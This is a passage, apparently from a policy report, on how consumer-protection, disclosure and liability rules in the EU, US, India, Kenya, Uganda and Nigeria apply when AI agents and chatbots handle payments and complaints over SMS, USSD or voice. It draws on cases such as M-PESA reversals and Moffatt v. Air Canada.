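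Luzak objects that the ruling relies on customers to look for information, when research suggests that few do. The Court didn't ask whether people who order by post have internet access. She would have preferred sellers to contact the customer, for example by ringing to explain the form or by emailing it. Her objection is even stronger for basic phones, where a link may be useless. Article 8(7) partly addresses it by also requiring the seller to confirm the contract and supply the missing information on a "durable medium". The customer then gets the details without asking, but only after ordering.

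### Is a text, a chat or a recording durable?

A durable medium lets the customer store information addressed to her personally, refer to it for as long as she is likely to need it, and reproduce it unchanged. Paper and email qualify. The Court held in 2012 that a link to an ordinary web page doesn't qualify, because the company can change the page.

The Court's fact sheet *Electronic commerce and contractual obligations* (2020) describes a closer case, from 2017. The Austrian bank BAWAG sent notices to a mailbox inside its online banking service. Customers could view, reproduce and download the notices, which stayed unchanged for an adequate period. The Court accepted that such a mailbox could be a durable medium if the bank had no way to alter the messages. But the bank also had to draw customers' attention to a new notice, for example by emailing an address they regularly used. A text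 alert would presumably also be enough, at least for customers who can then open the mailbox.

By this test, an SMS is probably enough for a short notice, because it stays on the phone and the sender can't change it. But a cheap handset may have room for only a few messages, and its owner may lose it. A text is therefore safer for a 14-day cancellation notice than for the terms of a three-year loan.

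A chat thread counts if the customer can keep it and the company can't edit or delete what it has sent, which rules out messages that disappear automatically and chat histories that the company can rewrite in its own app. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, advises companies to tell customers when they can keep a timestamped record of a chat.

A call recording that only the company holds doesn't satisfy the law, because the customer can't store or replay it. An audio file sent to her might, but a basic phone may be unable to save it. USSD doesn't satisfy the law at all, so a company that takes complaints by USSD would need to text the customer a copy of what she wrote.

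### Two American rules

The U.S. E-SIGN Act, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, lets companies use electronic records where a law requires them to inform a consumer in writing, but only if she consents. The company must first tell her about any right to paper copies, how to withdraw her consent, which records it covers and what equipment she needs. She must then consent in a way that shows she can open the records. A texted YES shows that she can receive texts, but the required statement is far too long for one text.

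Under the Act, a phone call or other oral communication, or a recording of one, can't replace a written consumer disclosure unless another law provides otherwise. A US lender must generally refuse a loan in writing, so an automated call that explains the refusal isn't enough, even if the lender sends the applicant a recording. The refusal text drafted earlier could be an acceptable form if the applicant had already completed the consent steps and could keep the message.

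A customer may still be able to sign a contract by voice. A court opinion published by the law firm Severson & Werson quotes the Act's legislative history, according to which a system that turns a voice into a digital file can create an electronic record. However, the company couldn't use speech for the written disclosures that go with the contract.

The rules for remittances, transfers that people in the United States send abroad, leave much more room for texts and phone calls. Under *§ 1005.31 Disclosures*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the provider must tell the sender, before they pay, the transfer amount, the fees, the total, the exchange rate and the sum the recipient will get. The provider may give these figures aloud if the whole transaction takes place orally by phone, and by text or in a mobile app if the whole transaction takes place that way.

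These texts don't have to be in a form the sender can keep, and the provider can spread the figures over several messages. The provider must use the language in which she mainly dealt with it. It can't put the figures behind a link, because she could then skip them. In Walbusch, by contrast, the Court accepted a link for the model form.

Suppose the mother lived in Ohio and sent the school fees from there. The figures would fit in one text of 137 characters: "Transfer Amount USD 100.00. Transfer Fees USD 4.99. Total USD 104.99. Exchange Rate 1 USD = 125.00 KES. Total to Recipient KES 12,500.00." The provider must also explain how to cancel, which would take a second text.

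She wouldn't see that the money was going to the wrong school, even though every figure would be right. The rule doesn't require the recipient's name until the receipt, which must include the school's address or phone number only if she supplied it. She normally has only 30 minutes to cancel, but the provider may mail the receipt the next business day, or send it with her next statement if the money comes from an account it holds for her. Adding " To St Mary's, Siaya." to the first text would use 21 of the 23 characters left and could reveal the mistake in time.

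The form of a reply to a complaint depends on its outcome. If the provider agrees that it made the error the sender described, it can tell her orally, but if it disagrees, it must explain in writing. (A later section covers India's rule on objecting to a payment by SMS.)

### Loans and other financial services sold at a distance

Article 8(4) of the Consumer Rights Directive doesn't cover financial services. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) added a separate chapter for them and left Article 8(4) off the list of older provisions that apply to them. Member states had to apply the new rules from 19 June 2026. Some were late, including Ireland, whose minister for finance signed its version on 3 July, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

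A company that sells by phone can give the customer less information during the call if she explicitly agrees. It must still tell her who it is, what the service is, the total price, whether other taxes or costs may apply, and whether she can withdraw. It must also tell her what other information is available, and supply that information on a durable medium immediately after the contract is made.

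The articles contain no similar exception for text messages. A company can put the same five facts first and layer the rest behind them, but it must present everything before the contract. The customer must also be able to view, save and print it all as one document, which isn't possible on a basic phone. An SMS agent would therefore need a second channel before completing the sale. The directive's introduction is more flexible, allowing information to follow immediately after the contract if the medium the customer chose makes earlier delivery impossible. A company could cite this passage, but the articles grant that delay only for phone calls.

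The company must also give "adequate explanations" before the contract, free of charge. These should let the customer judge whether the service suits her needs and finances, and they include what happens if she pays late. According to the introduction, repeating the standard information may not be enough. An SMS agent that answered every question by resending its first message would probably not meet this requirement.

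More specialised laws take priority over these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) gives the laws on investments and insurance as examples. Ordinary consumer loans have their own directive, which Inside Privacy lists among the laws that guarantee human intervention when customers deal with automated systems.

### When can a customer insist on a person?

If the company uses "online tools", the customer can request and obtain help from a person before she enters the contract. That person must use the same language as the pre-contract information. According to the directive's introduction, this help should be free and available during business hours, so a customer buying a loan from an agent at midnight could have to wait until morning to talk to someone.

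After the contract is made, the right applies only in "justified cases". The European Parliament and Council give three examples in the introduction: renewing a contract, major difficulties for the customer, and a need for further explanation of the terms. They add that a request at this stage shouldn't place an undue burden on the company.

The directive doesn't define "online tools", but its introduction mentions fully automated "chatbots, roboadvice, interactive tools or similar means". A bank's automated WhatsApp agent clearly qualifies. A voice bot on an ordinary phone line could count as "similar means", because it does the same job and a confused caller needs a person just as much. But "online" normally refers to the internet, and the directive deals with phone calls in separate paragraphs.

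Mason Hayes & Curran describes the Irish right as covering purchases "online or over the phone". This supports including voice bots, although it is a law firm's summary, not the regulations' wording. It is uncertain whether the right covers SMS agents, for the same reasons as with voice bots. A court that gave weight to the rule's purpose would probably apply it to both, but a company can avoid the question by connecting anyone who replies HUMAN to a person.

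The right has limited value for someone refused a loan. It is meant to help her understand a contract the lender is proposing, and after a refusal there may be no contract to explain. The GDPR gives her a separate right to human intervention in significant decisions that are fully automated, whichever channel the lender uses. EU data protection authorities interpret this as a review by someone with the authority to change the decision, which is much closer to what she needs.

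In the case of the misdirected school fees, the directive applies mainly when the mother signs up for the payment service, because where a customer makes an initial agreement and then a series of similar transactions, these rules cover only the agreement. She could ask for a person before she joined. To reach a person after the wrong payment, she would have to argue that losing 12,500 shillings was a major difficulty under that agreement. Even if she succeeded, the directive wouldn't require that person to return the money. The 14-day right to withdraw wouldn't help either, since it too applies only to the agreement.

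Outside financial services, EU consumers have no general right to demand a human when they deal with a chatbot, according to Inside Privacy. Sellers must still give consumers a way to contact them directly, quickly and effectively, so a chatbot can't be the only means of contact.

| Rule | What the narrow channel can carry | What needs a second channel |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 12 | A written explanation by text, or a spoken one if the person asks and proves her identity | Any part too long to be clear by text or speech |
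| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 8(4) | The main features, seller, price, right to withdraw and length of the contract | The other information and the model form, then confirmation on a durable medium (possibly SMS) |
| E-SIGN Act | Written disclosures by text, if the consumer has consented and can keep them | The long statement before consent, and written disclosures for anyone reached only by voice |
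| US remittance rules | Prices and cancellation rights, by text or aloud | A written receipt the sender can keep |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673, phone sales | Five main facts, if the customer explicitly agrees | Everything else, on a durable medium immediately afterwards |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673, text or chat sales | The same five facts first | The full information as one document, before the contract, if the phone can't save and print it |
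| Directive (EU) 2023/2673, human intervention | The request for a person | The person, if the channel connects only to software |

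## What happens when mobile money users dispute a payment?

By March 2025, M-PESA was receiving 4,000 requests a day to reverse payments, or nearly 1.5 million a year, and anyone with a basic phone can make one by text. Researchers have surveyed mobile money users about their complaints and run a randomised trial of help with disputes. This is some of the best evidence on whether people can get money back through a narrow channel.

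However, in these disputes the customer or a fraudster made the payment, not an AI agent that had misread an instruction. The evidence therefore shows whether people reach the company, what complaining costs them and how often they recover money, but not whether a company would accept blame for its own software. Many of the people surveyed also had more options than the mother in Kisumu, because three-quarters of those in Kenya and over half of those in Uganda used smartphones.

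### Reversing an M-PESA payment by text

Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal* lists four ways to ask for a reversal. Two use smartphone apps, and a third uses Zuri, a chatbot on WhatsApp. Only the fourth works on a basic phone:

1. The sender forwards the whole M-PESA receipt to the number 456.
2. She gets a text from "Reversal" confirming that the process has started and promising an update within two hours.
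3. Safaricom contacts the recipient, who can approve or decline.
4. If the recipient approves, the money comes back.

If the recipient declines the reversal, it stops. According to People Daily's *Can you get your money back after a wrong M-Pesa transfer?* (2026), Safaricom then tells the sender to ask the recipient directly or go to the police, and it doesn't guarantee a refund. One customer who had been through this asked on X what the point of reversal was.

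The request suits a narrow channel well because the receipt identifies the payment, so the sender doesn't have to type anything. But a forwarded receipt doesn't show Safaricom what went wrong, whereas the M-PESA app asks for a reason, such as a wrong amount or recipient. The missing reason hardly matters for a mistyped number, but it is a bigger problem in the school fees case, where the receipt looks normal and the mother would have to explain the mistake.

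The apps have stricter conditions. The customer must have made the payment herself, in the same app, and the M-PESA app accepts requests only for payments that have just gone through. The mother found out after three weeks, so she would be too late to use that app. It's also unclear whether a payment made by an AI agent on her instructions would count as one she had made herself. Safaricom doesn't list these conditions for requests by text.

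Zuri asks customers for the transaction code and then for their M-PESA PIN, to confirm that the number is theirs. This protects them against someone else reversing their payments, but it also gets them used to entering their PIN when a chatbot asks, which a fraudster could exploit.

### Why does the recipient have a say?

Safaricom's instructions don't explain why it asks the recipient, but preventing fraud is a likely reason. Suppose a customer pays a trader for a sack of maize, carries it home and then forwards the receipt to 456. If Safaricom reversed every payment on request, the trader would lose both the maize and the money. *Easy Come, Easy Go* (Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut, 2025) reports that M-PESA's payment services for businesses prevent reversals to stop this kind of abuse.

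That could be a serious problem for the mother. Schools can collect fees through Paybill, one of these business services, where the payer enters the business's number and an account number. The payment request drafted earlier includes an account number, so it looks like a Paybill payment. If Doğan and colleagues are right, she may be unable to reverse it, even if the mistake is obvious. She would probably do better to call the school, which has an office, a list of its pupils and a reputation to protect, whereas someone who mistypes a number usually has to ask a stranger to return the money.

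Fraudsters also target recipients. They send a fake payment receipt, then ask the target to send the money "back". Blackmon and colleagues found that tricking people into reversing a payment was the most common type of fraud attempt in Kenya, and found the same in their Ugandan survey.

Doğan and colleagues collected 89 examples of scams from 73 Kenyans in an online survey in 2023. The most common type, with 32 reports, was a message imitating M-PESA, and some of these gave the new balance as "LOCKED". People mostly detected scams by checking whether the message came from M-PESA's official number, and some checked whether their balance had really changed. The respondents were mainly young, well-educated smartphone users, so other people may be easier to fool. Nine reports were of scams about education, such as a text from someone posing as a child at boarding school who asks her mother for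 money for a calculator. An AI agent that paid school costs on request would need to tell such a message from a real one.

Fake reversal requests make honest mistakes harder to fix. If a woman sends 2,000 shillings to a stranger by mistake and calls him to ask for it back, she sounds like a fraudster, and a careful recipient may refuse for that reason. Yet Safaricom advises her to call him if a reversal request is refused. A request through Safaricom is safer for both of them, because the recipient only has to agree and never sends a new payment.

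Asking the recipient protects traders, but it's a poor way to find out whether a payment was a mistake, since the recipient keeps the money by refusing. Safaricom could look for other evidence, such as a number that differs by one digit from one the sender pays every month, which would make a typing error very likely. An AI agent's record of its instructions might provide similar evidence. The next section considers who would have to produce that record.

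### How many people complain, and how many get money back?

Blackmon and colleagues' market surveys, which don't represent all users in either country, also asked about complaints.

| | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Sought redress, among people who had lost money | 43% | 27% |
| Recovered some or all of it, among redress seekers who had lost money | 41% | 20% |
| Were satisfied with the outcome, among all redress seekers | 68% | 61% |
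| Spent money on their complaint | 36% | Nearly 20% |
| Average amount spent by those who did | $3.09 | $4.32 |

Most people who lost money did not complain, and most of those who complained about a loss got nothing back. Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough estimate that complaining recovered money for about 18% of people with losses in Kenya and 5% in Uganda. The estimate is rough because the first row covers fraud, unexpected fees and poor service in the past year, while the second covers people's latest complaint, which in Kenya was most often about money sent to a wrong number.

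About half of the complaints didn't involve lost money, which could explain why satisfaction was so much higher than recovery. If everyone who made those complaints was satisfied, along with everyone who recovered some money, overall satisfaction would be about 70% in Kenya and 60% in Uganda, close to what the surveys found. Most people who lost money could therefore still have been dissatisfied. Most Kenyans who sought redress after losing money to fraud were.

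Complaining can cost more than the money it is likely to recover. People paid for airtime, or for travel if they went in person. If a complaint costs $3.09 and has a 41% chance of recovering the full amount, it is worthwhile on average only for losses above about $7.50. In Uganda, the same calculation gives $21.60, close to the median fraud loss there of $22. So for about half of Ugandan fraud victims, a complaint at the average cost wouldn't have been worth making. This calculation is too pessimistic for most people who complained, because they spent nothing. But it also assumes that everyone who recovered money got all of it back, and it leaves out the time it took to complain.

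To dispute a payment, a customer first has to reach someone. In a 2021 survey in Kenya, 17% of respondents said they had ever struggled to reach customer care when they needed it. In a later survey, 25% said this had happened in the past year alone. The first survey was by phone and the second in person, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that access has improved. Most people who sought redress phoned. In Uganda, poorer people were more likely than others to go in person and less likely to phone, so advice to "call customer care" may suit them least.

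People also need to know that they can complain and how. Among Ugandans overcharged by a cash agent, 53% thought the provider should compensate them, 18% would have known how to seek formal redress, and 4% did so. Including the complaints number on bills or receipts might help more of them than improving the complaints process.

Some of these problems are decisions the company makes about the user. When a company deducts a fee, for instance, the customer hasn't asked for anything and may not know what the fee is for. A third of Kenyans charged an unclear fee never found out what caused it, and 35% believed their account's rules didn't allow it. These people need an explanation before they can tell whether they have anything to contest.

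### Did most Kenyans recover money sent to a wrong number?

The Kenyan report gives conflicting figures for the share of people who could not recover money they had sent to a wrong number. The figure is 68% on page 7 but 32% on page 85. The two add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share who did recover their money.

According to the heading on page 85, most people could not recover the funds, which fits 68% better than 32%. But the Ugandan report has the same heading, so the writers may have copied it from one report to the other. Another edition of the Kenyan report also gives 68% in its summary, but this could repeat the same error. The Ugandan figure was 58%, and among Kenyan redress seekers who had lost money for any reason, 59% recovered nothing. Both are closer to 68% than to 32%, but neither shows which figure is correct.

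The Kenyan report has at least one other mistake of this sort. It says that 32% of people formally reported their last fraud attempt and that 79% took no action, which can't both be true of the same people. The survey's dataset is public, so counting the answers should show which wrong-number figure is right. Until someone does that count, 68% is the better guess, but it shouldn't be relied on.

The difference affects how often an agent should ask for confirmation. The 417-shilling threshold in the earlier example would rise to about 610 shillings if 32% of people got all their money back, and to about 1,300 if 68% did.

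### A trial of legal aid in Kampala

In *Empowering Consumers*, Chemin and Katurebe (2025) tested whether free legal help would resolve more disputes. Fieldworkers went door to door in randomly chosen parts of Kampala, Uganda's capital, looking for people who had been in a mobile money dispute in the past 90 days, had no lawyer and wanted legal aid. They surveyed 817 people between May and September 2022.

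Of the whole group, 48% had already contacted the provider to try to solve the problem, 17% had contacted a cash agent, and 34% had done nothing. Nobody had contacted a lawyer or a regulator. When asked about difficulties with mobile money, 42% said they couldn't work out how to reach customer care.

Chemin and Katurebe paired people who were similar in traits such as location, income and trust in the operators. They randomly chose one person in each pair to get help from the Centre of Technology Disputes Resolution, where a lawyer supervised a team of law students. The students advised people on which documents to bring and what to say, and sometimes went with them to the operator's service centre. If that failed, the centre rang the operator, then wrote to it, then sent a final warning with a deadline of seven working days. After that, it took the case to the regulators.

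About a year after the first survey, the researchers reinterviewed 656 of the participants. In the group with help, 37% said their dispute had been resolved, compared with 30% in the group without help. The paper describes this as a 23% increase, which is correct relative to the 30%, but the gain is only 7 percentage points, or about one additional resolution for every 14 people helped.

The estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 14 points. The result is significant only at the 10% level in the main regression, though it just reaches the usual 5% level in two other tests in the paper. Participants also reported the outcome themselves, and those who had received free help may have been more willing to call a dispute resolved.

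Trust in mobile money also rose by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of households that had borrowed money in the past year rose from 50% to 59%. Chemin and Katurebe think people who got help kept using mobile money and so found it easier to borrow through it.

### Why did the help work?

The threat of legal action was hardly credible, though Chemin and Katurebe had expected it to be effective. One operator signed an agreement to cooperate with the centre but resolved no cases through it, and the other never signed. During the project, Uganda's central bank issued rules that let it require operators to resolve complaints within 24 hours. Yet when the centre forwarded cases to one of the two regulators, it got no reply. In an interview, a regulator asked the researchers to send in their cases. When they said they already had, the regulator suggested going to court.

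Arbitration and the courts were no more useful. The operators' contracts send disputes to arbitration. One arbitrator charged at least $750, but the average dispute was worth about $25 in purchasing-power terms. The small claims court told the centre it heard only cases between individuals, although its own rules allow a person to sue a company. It suggested the high court, which said the cases were too small.

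Guidance and persistence seemed to help. A trader, called Moses in the paper, lost 200 Ugandan shillings every time he put money into his account. He had rung his operator, MTN, but gave up after a long wait. A law student rang MTN, learned of a short code that lists a customer's subscriptions, and found that Moses was paying for a service that plays music to callers. Once the service was cancelled, the deductions stopped. Moses had needed only that code, which would have fitted easily into a text message.

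Another customer, Rehema, entered the wrong PIN four times, and her operator, Airtel, blocked her account for a year. She tried to contest the decision in person, but Airtel sent her away because she had brought her national ID number without the card. A student went back with her once she had the card, and Airtel unblocked the account, which still held her money.

The centre also helped senders get their money back. One man sent 125,000 Ugandan shillings to the wrong number and rang Airtel at once. Airtel blocked the transaction but didn't return the money until the centre followed up. In another case, the centre rang both the operator and the recipient, and the sender got the money back.

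However, the trial didn't test guidance separately from legal threats, since everyone in the treatment group was entitled to both. The conclusion that guidance produced the results is based on how individual cases went, and at least one case is evidence against it. A woman had repeatedly failed to get help with 25,000 shillings that never reached a friend in Congo, and Airtel refunded her after the centre sent a warning letter. Operators may also have taken callers from a legal centre more seriously than they would a helpful neighbour.

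The results by type of dispute don't settle this either. The gain was 9 points in cases that Chemin and Katurebe attribute to the operator, such as blocked accounts, unclear fees and payments that never arrived. It was about 6 points for fraud and slightly negative for money missing from an account, but these two estimates are very imprecise because they come from only 108 and 86 cases. None of the three groups includes payments to a wrong number, so we can't use the trial to estimate how much someone in the mother's position would gain from help.

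Safaricom suggests going to the police when a recipient refuses, but doing so had mixed results in Kampala. In one case, the centre obtained transaction details from the operator, and the police used them to arrest a thief and recover 1.5 million shillings. In another, a cash agent had used a customer's phone to send 486,500 shillings to his mother, and the police asked the customer for 150,000 shillings to help her get it back.

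### What did the help cost?

The centre cost $2,709 a month to run. If the extra 7 points apply to everyone who was offered help, it increased the number of disputes resolved by about 29. Even if all the work had taken only one month, each extra resolution would have cost about $93, far more than most of the disputes were worth. Chemin and Katurebe estimate the extra money recovered at only $703 and conclude that the project didn't pay for itself on that measure, though they note that this leaves out wider benefits such as better access to loans.

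They suggest that one person who is comfortable with bureaucracy could do the same job for $568 a month, less than the $703 gain. But this compares one month of costs with the gain from the whole project, and two months of help would cost more than the gain. The $703 is also adjusted for Uganda's lower prices, while the costs appear to be in unadjusted dollars. At the exchange rate in Blackmon and colleagues' survey, the gain would be about $230. A cheaper helper may still be worth paying for, but this calculation doesn't show that.

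An AI agent could do part of the job for much less money. It could have told Moses about the short code or reminded Rehema to bring her card, and it could keep ringing a company that doesn't answer, but it couldn't have gone to the service centre with her. Chemin and Katurebe had planned to give a third group only a web page with template letters and contact details, but dropped this group because of the budget and the number of participants required. It would have shown whether information is enough without a person's help, which designers of such an agent would want to know.

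### What can regulators learn from complaints logs?

Company records cover far more disputes than any survey. *Leveraging customer complaints data to monitor consumer protection in mobile services* (Bird, Longman and Mazer, 2021) analysed the logs that four Ugandan mobile operators sent to the communications regulator for 2019 and part of 2020. The logs contained nearly four million records, or over 200,000 a month, and covered all mobile services, including mobile money. Almost all the complaints came through call centres.

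The operators recorded complaints so differently that their records were hard to compare. In 2019, one used 20 categories of complaint and another used 18,576, many of them the same category spelled differently. Some operators counted every customer enquiry as a complaint and others did not. A regulator could easily have concluded that the company with the most careful records had the worst service.

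Logs also leave out users who don't report their problems. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Financial Services, Consumer Protection, and Dispute Resolution in Uganda* reports on a 2020 phone survey of 830 Ugandan users. Of those with a serious problem, 61% took no action, and only 40% of those who acted resolved it, so about 16% of users with a serious problem resolved it by acting. Bird and colleagues give 12%, but that appears to be the share of all users, including the roughly one-fifth who had no problem.

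They suggest combining complaints with transaction records, so that a problem a few customers report can lead to refunds for everyone it affected. This recommendation would be especially useful for AI agents, because an agent that misreads "St Mary's" for one parent may well do so for others. One complaint could then prompt the company to check every payment to that school, including those from parents who haven't yet noticed the mistake or can't easily complain.

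### Complaint chatbots

Some regulators now take complaints by chatbot. The central bank of the Philippines has one called BOB, which people can reach through Facebook, the bank's website or SMS. Innovations for Poverty Action's *In the Philippines, Chatbots Help Consumer Voices Be Heard by Financial Institutions* describes an analysis of 1.37 million messages from BOB's first year, August 2020 to July 2021.

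Only 20% of the conversations reached the end. Some people may have left because they had found what they needed, but others got stuck at the first menu, which let them make a new complaint, check an old one or read common questions. Many people understandably described their problem instead of choosing an option, and BOB referred them to the call centre. A current language model could easily handle such a reply.

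BOB identified the subject of 55% of complaints immediately and 74% after asking follow-up questions. This saved staff a lot of sorting, but they still had to deal with the rest. Most users were in the capital region and came through Facebook or the website, so BOB did little in its first year for people in rural areas with basic phones. The researchers suggested promoting the SMS option.

These figures don't measure how often people got their money back. The article mentions one customer, Kitty, who had waited months for a refund from her bank and received it six days after she contacted BOB. Banks may well respond more to a message from the central bank than to one from a customer, but one case isn't enough to establish how often contacting BOB leads to a refund.

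There is even less evidence from elsewhere. CCAF (2024), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes how the Bank of Ghana upgraded its complaints chatbot and began collecting data through WhatsApp, SMS and IVR, but not what happened to the complaints. In the United States, the CFPB (2023) found that banks' own chatbots could help with basic questions but were less effective with more complex problems. Today's models are much more capable than the ones the CFPB reviewed, but they still can't refund a payment unless the bank authorises them to.

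Innovations for Poverty Action's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Consumer Assistance Chatbots in the Philippines* describes a tool for testing newer chatbots. It simulates customers with different problems and checks the answers they get from the central bank's chatbot and financial companies' chatbots. The project's results were due in 2026. The tool could test the same complaint many times, in principle also by SMS. However, it can assess only the chatbots' advice, not whether customers get redress, because simulated customers have no money to recover.

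Few complaints in the Philippines reach a formal ruling. When a customer and a company can't agree, the central bank offers mediation. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, mediation succeeded in 74% of cases in 2025, down from 84.4% in 2024. The bank thinks the rate may have fallen because more people know they have other options, such as asking the bank to decide the case. It handled 68 of those formal complaints in 2025. By the end of the year, it had decided 11 and dismissed 20, and 37 were still pending.

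## Who has to prove what the agent was told to do?

In most legal systems, a person who claims money has to prove her case. If she dealt with the agent over a narrow channel, she has little evidence, and phone calls and USSD sessions leave her no transcript. The mother in Kisumu has a receipt, but it fits both her account and the company's, and any fuller record is probably on the company's computers. The result can therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is unclear.

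### The chatbot answer that Moffatt saved

The small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how much a saved message can help. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, ruled out applications after travel.

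Moffatt had to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely true than not. The main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. When Moffatt emailed it to Air Canada, an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The airline later argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave customers. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

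Someone who heard the same answer on the phone would have had no screenshot. Moffatt also relied on a phone call, in which an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. The decision mentions no recording of the call, but the tribunal accepted the figure because Air Canada was in the best position to know its own fares and offered no evidence of a different fare. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. If a party fails to produce relevant evidence and doesn't adequately explain why, a tribunal may assume that the evidence would have hurt its case.

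An adverse inference could help a caller when the company behind her agent doesn't produce its logs. But a tribunal doesn't have to draw one, and may accept an explanation such as a policy of deleting recordings after 30 days. The facts were also easier to prove in Moffatt's case, which depended on what the chatbot had told the customer, whereas the mother has to prove what she told the agent. If she texted her instruction, her phone may still have the message, but "Pay St Mary's" doesn't show which school she meant.

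### India puts the burden on the bank

India has some of the most detailed rules on disputing a payment by text. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on 'Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability'* (2026) announced seven sets of directions on 24 June 2026, one for each type of bank. They apply to payments from 1 January 2027. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Regional Rural Banks* directions (2026), a dispute works like this:

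1. The bank must immediately send the customer an SMS about any electronic payment above ₹500, free of charge. The alert gives details such as the amount, the time and the recipient.
2. The alert includes a number to which she can text an objection.
3. The bank's systems record when the alert arrived and when she replied.
4. The bank registers a report of fraud as a complaint and immediately sends her a complaint number, with the date and time it received the report.
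5. The bank investigates and must answer within 45 days, or 60 if the payment crossed a border.
6. If it rejects the complaint, it must give her the reason.

The bank has to prove that the customer is liable. She can complain from a basic phone, and the acknowledgement gives her proof of when she did. She may need that proof because some of her rights depend on reporting within five days.

*ELP IBC Update* (2026), a note by the Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice, explains that banks already bore the burden of proof under earlier rules. In 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about ₹3.8 million to the victim of a SIM swap, in which a fraudster moves someone's phone number to a new SIM card. The court held that the bank couldn't refuse a refund merely by proving that its system had generated or accepted a one-time password.

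The final rules give customers less evidence than the Reserve Bank of India first proposed. Its March draft for *Local Area Banks* (2026) would have required banks to answer within 30 days and to support a rejection with details such as password, SMS and transaction logs. The final version for rural banks requires "supporting details, if any", so a customer may receive a reason she can't check.

### Would the Indian rules cover an agent's mistake?

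The directions protect customers against "fraudulent" payments. These include payments by someone who obtained the customer's credentials through fraud, payments the customer approved under coercion, and payments she didn't authorise.

Suppose an Indian father's agent sends ₹10,000 to the wrong school. Nobody cheated or threatened him, so he has to argue that he didn't authorise the payment. This will be difficult if he approved it with his own PIN. If the agent paid under a standing permission, he can say that he authorised a payment to one school and the agent paid another.

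His best argument may rest on an unusual definition. A "third-party breach" is a failure by someone in the system other than the bank or the customer, such as a payment app provider. The directions treat a payment caused by such a breach as unauthorised, and every unauthorised payment as fraudulent. An honest mistake by an outside company's agent could therefore count as fraud. The bank would reply that the definition is about security failures, and that the agent was the father's helper, not part of the payment system. The text doesn't settle this. He would have a better case if the bank itself ran the agent, because the bank's negligence includes system malfunctions that lead to unauthorised payments.

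The March draft would have been worse for him. It counted a payment as authorised if it was made by a third party that the customer had registered with the bank and approved through a standing instruction. An agent could easily fit that description. The final version for rural banks leaves the definition out.

A customer who gives an agent his PIN may also be considered negligent. The directions list "providing credentials for carrying out transactions to another person" as an example of customer negligence, even if unintentional. The company that runs the agent is legally a person, even though the software isn't. If a thief stole the PIN from that company, the bank could blame the customer for losses up to the time he reported them. If the agent simply made a mistake, the customer's negligence matters only if the payment first counts as fraudulent.

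The classification makes a large difference to what he recovers from the ₹10,000:

| How the bank classifies the payment | What the father gets back |
|---|---|
| Caused by the bank's negligence | ₹10,000, even if he never reported it |
| Third-party breach, reported within five days | ₹10,000 |
| Third-party breach, reported later | Whatever the bank's own policy allows |
| Fraud made possible by his negligence, reported within five days | ₹8,500, once in his life |
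| Authorised, with no fraud | Nothing under these directions |

The ₹8,500 comes from a temporary compensation scheme for small losses. The scheme covers frauds in the first year, and he must report to both the bank and the national cybercrime service. A customer who carelessly revealed his PIN to a fraudster could recover most of his money, while one whose agent made a mistake with no fraud involved might recover none.

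The mother would also have missed the five-day limit, because she learned of her mistake after three weeks. An Indian bank would have alerted her immediately, but if the alert named the recipient only as "St Mary's", she would have had no reason to object. Economic Laws Practice warns that banks may treat a customer's failure to read alerts as a sign of negligence.

### The United States and Nigeria

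In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts. As it stood in 2025, a bank that wanted to hold a customer liable for a disputed payment had to prove that she had authorised it. But a payment generally didn't count as unauthorised if she had given the person who made it her card, code or other means of access. According to the official commentary, if she lets a relative use her card and he goes beyond her instructions, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that he may no longer use it.

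It is uncertain how this applies to software, and Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing US law can't hold an AI agent itself responsible. A bank could argue that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent, or that she made the payment herself using software. Either argument would leave her with the loss unless she could recover it from that company.

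Wells Fargo is telling customers that they are responsible for how their AI agents handle their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). A bank's terms can't remove rights that federal law gives its customers, but they matter a great deal where the law is unclear. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers.

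Regulation E gives customers more access to evidence than the Indian directions do. A bank that rejects a complaint must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, provide copies of the documents it relied on. But those documents may show only the payment, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer allowed it to spend (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). The agent's company would have that information, but Regulation E may not require the company to hand it over.

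Nigeria's central bank and telecoms regulator have drafted rules that avoid the need for proof in simple cases. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *National Framework on Failed Airtime & Data Transactions* covers phone credit bought through channels including SMS and USSD. If a bank takes the money but the purchase fails, the customer should get an automatic refund within 30 seconds. The companies share status codes for each purchase, so the customer doesn't have to show that it failed. They must also block purchases for numbers that don't exist.

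If the customer enters somebody else's number by mistake, the purchase succeeds. She then has to complain to the phone company, which needs the recipient's consent to take the credit back. If the recipient doesn't answer, the draft requires an affidavit or a notarised letter, which could easily cost more than the credit. An agent's misunderstanding would cause the same difficulty, because the systems would record an ordinary successful purchase.

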